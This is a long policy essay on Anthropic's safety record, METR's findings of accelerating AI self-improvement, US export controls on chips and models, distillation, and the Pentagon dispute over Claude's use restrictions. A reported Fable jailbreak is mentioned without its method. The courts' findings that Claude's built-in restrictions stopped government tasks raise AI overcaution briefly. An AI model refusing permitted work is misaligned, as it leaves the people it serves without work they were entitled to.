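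The conclusion is also only about Anthropic, but anyone choosing which developer to back needs a comparison, because Anthropic could be unsafe and still be safer than OpenAI or xAI. The organisers make one comparison, in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They argue that Anthropic has advanced self-improving AI more aggressively than any other company by concentrating on coding. If true, this is a serious problem for people who want Anthropic to lead, but the claim is hard to check because no outsider has published a similar measurement for the other companies.

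The Center for AI Safety also argues that Anthropic's leaders built and fund most AI safety organisations, which discourages those organisations from criticising the company. It calls these leaders "roughly" the field's only funders, which sounds exaggerated. But if even a weaker version of the claim is true, silence from safety groups is poor evidence that Anthropic behaves well. The founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, which could increase this influence even if their motives are generous.

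Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement. Amodei had, however, already answered many of the same charges in his exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner who had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. thezvi lists Calvin's nine examples, which fall into three groups:

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Designing its own chips, $500 billion of compute deals, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research | These are ordinary business and predate his call for a slowdown |
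| Dropping the unilateral pause, and adding a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | The company needed the flexibility |
| The letter to Congress, the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed this list. Besides Mythos and the biology safeguards, he cited Anthropic's support for a Californian transparency law, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control and its dispute with the Pentagon.

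Amodei's list is largely about misuse, public information and government policy, where Anthropic has a good case. Calvin's examples are more about how fast the company builds powerful AI and what would make it stop. Calling the compute deals ordinary business doesn't answer his complaint that Anthropic behaves like an ordinary competitor in the area it says is most dangerous.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

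METR has measured that speed. From 12 August to 29 October it examined internal data at Anthropic, including the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with staff. It published its findings on 5 November, and thezvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The calculation uses Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is less certain overall and would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

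METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of it. AI still mostly helps by assisting human researchers. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. Researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

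The index could also exaggerate the change. It covers tasks that are easy to mark, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR saw no obstacle that would clearly stop progress within the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and both favor redaction.

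METR also found that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This was the second problem with the company's reporting on automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic offered these reports as the main replacement for its old promise to pause, so their quality matters a lot.

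On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

The findings count against the idea that a careful leader slows the field. Anthropic, the leader, has itself sped up. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it finished training one unreleased model in September or October, around the time Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down. Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next.

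This doesn't make Amodei a hypocrite, because he asked for a coordinated slowdown and never promised to slow down alone. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests that a company can slow its competitors by convincingly committing to a slower approach itself. Anthropic hasn't tried this since it dropped its unilateral promise.

Nobody has shown that Anthropic's speed made its rivals faster. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who worries about losing control of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* reports that he said OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI anyway because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He didn't name Anthropic, but the race models predict this reaction when a rival gets ahead, and Anthropic gives almost the same reason for its own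 pace.

Acceleration also means that a company gives up more progress when it holds back. If OpenAI has sped up as much as Anthropic, it would now lose as much progress in an eleven-day pause as it would have lost in a three-week pause before. A company that wouldn't pause alone at the old speed has even less reason to do so now.

### What rivals copied

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's good practices. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and by February 2025 METR could also list frameworks from Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic to study the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 in the summer, after Anthropic did the same with Mythos.

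Anthropic's example is not the only reason other developers have adopted similar practices. Governments asked companies for safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, and any developer whose model is good at hacking has its own reasons to release it carefully.

Embedded evaluators are the most promising case. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The public should therefore learn more from these reports than from METR's November report, which came from a separate project in which Anthropic could remove whatever it liked. By mid-November, OpenAI had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

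Practices that lose customers have spread much less. Amodei says that, as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to businesses under Chinese control. A race to the top depends on customers rewarding the careful company, but some may prefer rivals that are more permissive about biology.

The influence may also have run in the other direction. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival behaved badly, and ten months later Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals continued. Anthropic may not have been imitating OpenAI, since both were under the same pressure. The companies have converged on sharing more information about the risks while remaining free to continue development.

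## Restricting China's access to chips and models

The American effort to restrict China is the largest deliberate attempt to shift influence over frontier AI between countries. Since 2022 the US government has limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 it extended the limits to chips they rent abroad. American developers are also trying to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. Amodei supports such restrictions because he thinks a larger lead would give democracies time to slow down. That would work only if the restrictions enlarged the lead and someone then used it to slow down.

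### Controlling the chips

A company that wants to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese buyer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). They were meant to limit which chips China could buy or make. BIS gave military advantage as the reason, so this did not begin as an AI safety policy.

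A chipmaker can respond to a technical limit by designing a chip that falls just below it. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with a test of performance density, roughly the computing power packed into a given area of chip. It also required sellers to notify it about some chips in a "grey zone" below the new limit. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments that reached China indirectly. In December 2024, BIS added rules against China's own production of advanced chips, announced in its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

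Since then the US has moved to tighten its controls and then to loosen them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In July the administration let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China.

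The US made a bigger concession in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China the much more powerful H200 chip, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the US government takes a 25% fee on these sales.

### Renting chips abroad

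Chinese developers could also rent chips they weren't allowed to import. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely ends this for advanced AI chips.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule applies anywhere in the world and to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between them.

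The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That is about half the number of chips used to train South Korea's A.X K1, which is far behind the frontier. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips for small experiments, but not for a flagship model.

The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company needs permission, and VOA reports that some operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get it. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Separately, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is ultimately American and the seller files monthly reports.

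Enforcement depends on knowing who the customers are, including those who rent through an intermediary. If a data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and that the bill has not become law.

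BIS reviews applications under the remote-access rule case by case, as it does for H200 sales. It could therefore allow a Chinese company to buy H200s but refuse a Malaysian data centre a licence to rent H100s to the same company, or the reverse. How much compute Chinese developers lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and nobody can predict that from the rules.

### Limiting distillation

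Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer might send Claude many programming problems, collect the solutions and train its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than paying experts to write the solutions or working out how to train a model to find them.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has said the improvements in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation.

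American developers respond by looking for suspicious patterns of use and blocking the accounts involved. They also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, so copiers see only the answers. Each company chooses its own measures, which do little if a rival's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

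Chip controls and distillation limits affect different stages of training. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power in a single long run. Post-training improves how the model does particular tasks, and distillation, which uses another model's answers, helps most at this stage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that distillation limits would therefore soon slow smaller updates, while limits on remote computing would mainly affect the flagship models.

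The distillation limits may matter more now than they would have a few years ago. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training would grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers need to make a similar shift, they will also need far more of the material that distillation provides.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the gap combine many tests into one score, then use the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. CAISI combines its test results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to each of its five fields.

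It then puts ability on a scale where every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If GPT-5.5 had a 90% chance of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have about a 40% chance.

Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability to compare countries. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which gives a similar comparison because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to hacking. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, instead used METR's estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer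 called the report partly advocacy.

| Estimate | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
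| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months in 2026, depending on the test. Some other measures make the gap look much smaller, but a small percentage difference can mean a large difference in rank. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. The leading Gemini and Kimi models on Arena in November also had ratings less than 3% apart, but the Kimi model ranked twentieth.

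Kimi K3 shows how quickly impressions of the AI race can change. In July it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding comparison, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that its release had "reset the AI race overnight". A week later, British and American government testers found it well behind the leading American models at hacking. By November the best Chinese model trailed by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* attributes part of that gap to a change in the index's tests, and suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months.

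Many customers care less about a gap of this size than about price. According to figures Kumari cites from Larridin, a company that tracks AI use, Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the cost of American models. But security officials worried about the most dangerous abilities have to consider the remaining 25%.

### What the controls have changed

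The controls probably contribute to the gap, but nobody can say how many months of it they account for. Epoch's comparison begins in 2023, after the first controls took effect, and some form of control has been in place ever since, so there is no period without controls to compare with. Over that time the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The clearest early effect of the chip restrictions was on running models rather than training them. In mid-2025, Chinese developers were releasing models that competed with American ones, but they didn't have enough chips to meet demand. Moonshot publicly admitted that Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

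Mint adds that this shortage helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. If DeepSeek can't get enough Nvidia chips to run its model, an American company that has them can run it instead. The controls may therefore have encouraged the release policy that makes misuse hardest to prevent. Chinese companies also publish weights for other reasons, such as attracting users and developers, so the controls are at most part of the explanation.

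The best evidence of an effect on training comes from Reuters' unnamed sources. One said that Moonshot, which prefers to rent its computing power overseas, expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access. Computing capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally come in about January 2027. The source thought it could slip to mid-2027.

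That delay would be about as long as the whole current gap, but it is an internal worst-case forecast. Moonshot has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for advanced Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe, where the same rule applies. It could still get some through licences.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but has fallen behind schedule. A source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The November rule is very unlikely to have caused this delay, but it could push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters as GLM-5.5. The company says GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size.

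If that is true, better design can replace some of the missing chips. Chinese developers have also found ways to reduce the computation in a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the others. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to look for such savings, although any company that wants cheaper products also has a reason to do so.

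Smuggling has replaced more of the missing chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If that is right, the controls would have worked much better with stricter enforcement. Punishment can also come late. In February 2026 the American company Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea without a licence. The shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026).

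Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute for American ones. Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform up to 50 quadrillion operations a second when running models, while Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. China has plenty of electricity, so it could use many more of the weaker chips, but it would have to manufacture them and keep them working together for months. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether it can. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks switching to Chinese chips could leave China less vulnerable to American restrictions later.

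A wider gap might also have nothing to do with China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries' models gain one point a month and China is six months behind. American progress then doubles while China's stays the same:

| Time after the American speed-up | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| Six months | 12 | 6 |
| One year | 18 | 9 |

When American developers speed up, China's lag in months doesn't grow at first, because Chinese developers are still matching progress that American ones made at the old speed. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. If other American developers sped up too and Chinese ones did not, the lag would have begun to grow during 2026 even without a new chip rule.

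The controls don't single out the less careful Chinese developers either. Triolo says Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, so losing overseas data centres should hurt them less than it hurts Moonshot and Alibaba. If the rule slows Alibaba more than DeepSeek, it will shift influence within China towards a developer with worse safety grades.

### Does a larger lead make restraint easier?

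People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed stricter controls so that it could get further ahead and feel more comfortable about slowing down. The events of 2026 give this idea little support. In September, Trump refused to slow down even though he thought America was ahead. Over the autumn the lead appeared to grow, and the government tightened the controls further.

His administration did become somewhat more open to outside evaluation of AI companies, but the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own requests for oversight explain this more simply than a few extra months of lead does.

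A government also has to feel that its lead is secure before it will give up any of it. Axios reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, until Kimi K3 was released. If one release can frighten Washington that much, the next might make it politically impossible to give up any of the lead, even if the lead is a year.

An agreement with China would avoid this problem by slowing both sides. Kumari describes a range of agreements that Amodei has suggested, starting with bans on certain dangerous uses and joint standards for testing. Limits on how fast AI improves itself would be harder, and a broad limit on AI progress would be hardest because each side would gain so much by cheating. Amodei says any deal must be either verifiable or narrow enough that a breach would not give the cheater a decisive military advantage.

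A larger American lead makes Chinese cheating on an AI agreement less dangerous to the United States, which could then accept weaker verification. But it also makes American cheating more dangerous to China, which would then want stronger verification. A larger lead could therefore make the United States more willing to sign and China less willing.

### Bargaining power and rivalry

Supporters of the controls can reply that China has already made concessions in exchange for relief from them. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its blacklist. On 9 October, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, each side suspended its new measure for a year. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2025) reports that China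 also agreed to license exports of gallium, germanium and other materials it had restricted since 2023.

So export controls give the United States bargaining power. But most of what it gained was the removal of restrictions that China announced ten days after the American rule, and China showed that it could retaliate effectively. The deal was also about trade, and when Washington relaxed the controls on the H200, it asked for a share of the revenue, not for any commitment on AI safety. Each restriction it trades for something else leaves it with less to offer.

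The clearest safety measure between the two governments is the hotline for AI incidents that emerged around Xi's state visit in September 2026. The controls didn't prevent it, but it isn't good evidence that American pressure produced it either. Before the meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to fears of a catastrophe, which both governments could have had even if their models were equally good. The full headline also cautioned against counting the two leaders out, and the outcome was a hotline without a slowdown.

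The controls probably make the rivalry more bitter, judging by Beijing's hostile response to Amodei's September proposal. American officials seem to expect this reaction. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations.

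Yet the government released the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. The two leaders evidently keep talking despite the controls, but we can't observe whether China would have offered more on safety without them.

If Chan is right that China will become less vulnerable as its own chips improve, the United States has more to bargain with now than it will have in a few years, which is a reason to negotiate soon instead of waiting for a bigger lead. It could negotiate through the licensing system, because BIS already attaches conditions to sales of the H200. For example, the buyer must screen its customers, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. BIS could also ask how the buyer tests its AI models, but none of the conditions it announced in January does so.

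## Government power over its own developers and over other countries' access

The US government can use its licensing powers against American developers and allied customers as well as against China. It did so in June 2026, when the developer was Anthropic. A few months earlier, in a separate dispute, it had tried to shut Anthropic out of all government and defence work. Having democracies lead in AI would in practice give much of the influence to the US government, and these cases are some of the best evidence of how it might use that influence.

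### The June directive

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to supply its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

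A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos without a licence. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the more widely used model, stayed restricted. The department lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored international access to Fable the next day, with tighter safeguards.

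*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the government acted after an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak in Fable and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months.

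Other accounts differ. Hoefer (*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026) mentions a security researcher who had seen the work and called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. A single-source report suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company. The government had not published its letter, so outsiders couldn't tell which account was right.

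If the danger was a jailbreak, nationality was a strange basis for restricting access. An American criminal could exploit the weakness as easily as a foreign one, while a Dutch hospital's security team would lose a tool for finding flaws in its own systems. The directive makes more sense as protection against foreign spies, but spies can open accounts under false names. The tighter safeguards probably helped, and the government could have asked for them without restricting foreigners' access.

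The directive also stretched Commerce's legal powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mondaq describes both treating an AI model as a controlled item and treating access to one as an export as novel. Hoefer worries that a series of private letters could come to act as a regulation without the public comment that normally precedes one.

OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a directive. On the day of the second letter, it said it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request and called it a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for this kind of cooperation, but OpenAI had a strong reason to volunteer because a competitor had just withdrawn its best models worldwide.

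### What allied users lost

Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Fable without warning, and that some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task. Customers who used the model through a large cloud platform lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platform.

Most foreign customers had no contractual remedy. Their continuity plans assumed that a supplier might fail, but Anthropic was obeying an order that it couldn't lawfully ignore. Customers also couldn't easily argue that the government had misapplied its criteria, since it had published none. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

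The interruption lasted less than three weeks and also affected American users. It matters more as a precedent, particularly for cyber security. Whatever Washington decides, attackers can use open-weight models or bypass a closed model's safeguards through an ordinary account. An ally whose defenders follow the rules could therefore lose its best defensive tools while its attackers keep most of theirs.

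### The dispute with the Pentagon

The US military began using Claude in connection with operations in 2024, according to an April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

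In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should set the limits, not a supplier. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's objection is easy to understand, because commanders would not want to have to ask a software company for an exception during an attack.

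On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even if that business was unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two different laws.

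### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and they disagreed:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, with Karen Henderson dissenting |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk under the law? | No | Yes |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's opinions? | Yes | No, it objected to the refusal of an essential contract term |
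| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Struck down one designation, the ban across government and the order to contractors | Let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of defence contract work |

Lin thought the government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's only remaining argument was "trust", which it said it had lost in Anthropic partly because of the company's statements to the press.

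The government's conduct also made its fear hard to believe. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Several agencies later discussed using Mythos. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but not that it could punish a supplier for criticising it.

In the Washington case, the majority worried about how Anthropic trains its models. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports the finding that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would fail when it was needed.

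These findings conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic can't change a model that the military is already running, but it could train the next one to refuse more. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch most such refusals, but no test covers every situation in a war. Government lawyers emphasized how opaque these models are, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But opacity is an argument against relying on any developer's model, including OpenAI's.

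The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The other law's list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took this to cover anyone who arranges or controls how a system works, whatever their motive. Henderson replied that Congress meant saboteurs, not an American company that openly states what its product won't do.

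On that reading, a contractor that insists on limits the Pentagon dislikes risks being labelled a threat to national security. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, thinks this risk will make them warier of defence work. CCIA joined a brief on Anthropic's side, so it is not neutral.

The courts' disagreement about retaliation is harder to reconcile, because the judges considered much the same events. Lin gave weight to officials' public statements, including Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance", while the majority gave weight to the contract term. The government may well have had both motives, in which case the retaliation question depends on whether it would have done the same to a less outspoken company that refused the same term.

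Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a prediction on. The court had not decided by mid-November, and the designation remained in force.

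### Can a company check a government?

Anthropic's refusal kept Claude, but not other AI, out of two kinds of work. A limit that only one company insists on can't restrain a government that can buy from another, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI and the Pentagon did reportedly agree on some kind of "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it in an internal memo as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not an impartial judge.

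Competition between developers limits each company's power, which also makes it harder for any of them to refuse a government. A single supplier would have more bargaining power, but the government would also be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act against it.

Hegseth's argument deserves more sympathy than his methods. Nobody elected Amodei, and in a democracy a chief executive should not normally decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. The argument is weaker where the law is out of date, as Anthropic says it is on surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by writing the two limits into law or rejecting them, and its decision would bind every developer.

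People who fear AI-enabled coups want military AI to be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can, but the appeals court treated a model that might refuse as a security risk. Both concerns are reasonable, because a refusal could stop an atrocity or get soldiers killed. The Pentagon demanded that the model be available for all *lawful* uses, so a model that refused only clearly illegal orders should in principle satisfy both sides. Such a model would be hard to build, because it would have to tell which orders are clearly illegal.

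### Can a government check a company?

The government could have refused to buy Claude, as Anthropic's lawyer pointed out at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Instead, the government tried to separate Anthropic from every company that sells to the military. The courts restrained the government fairly quickly, but only in part. Lin provisionally blocked the measures in her case on 26 March, less than a month after Trump's announcement, but the other designation survived.

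Anthropic says the blacklisting lost it billions of dollars in business, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. It could bear the loss because its other sales were growing fast. A small company that depended on defence contracts would probably have signed. Commercial success helps a developer stand up to a government, and people worried about corporate power tend to overlook this point in favour of wealthy developers.

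A government with strong powers over a developer does not automatically use them for safety, and none of these actions checked whether Anthropic builds AI safely. In March the government objected that the company placed too many restrictions on its models, and in June that users could get round the restrictions too easily. A government can have good reasons for both complaints. But it used a procurement law for the first and an export law for the second, and neither is designed to find out whether a developer can control its next model.

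### Criticism of Anthropic's military work

Anthropic's two limits look lenient to anyone who doesn't share the military's aims. They protect only Americans from mass surveillance, and Anthropic's policy also allowed offensive hacking. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation. When the Pentagon asked about the disputed overseas operation, he confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that one either.

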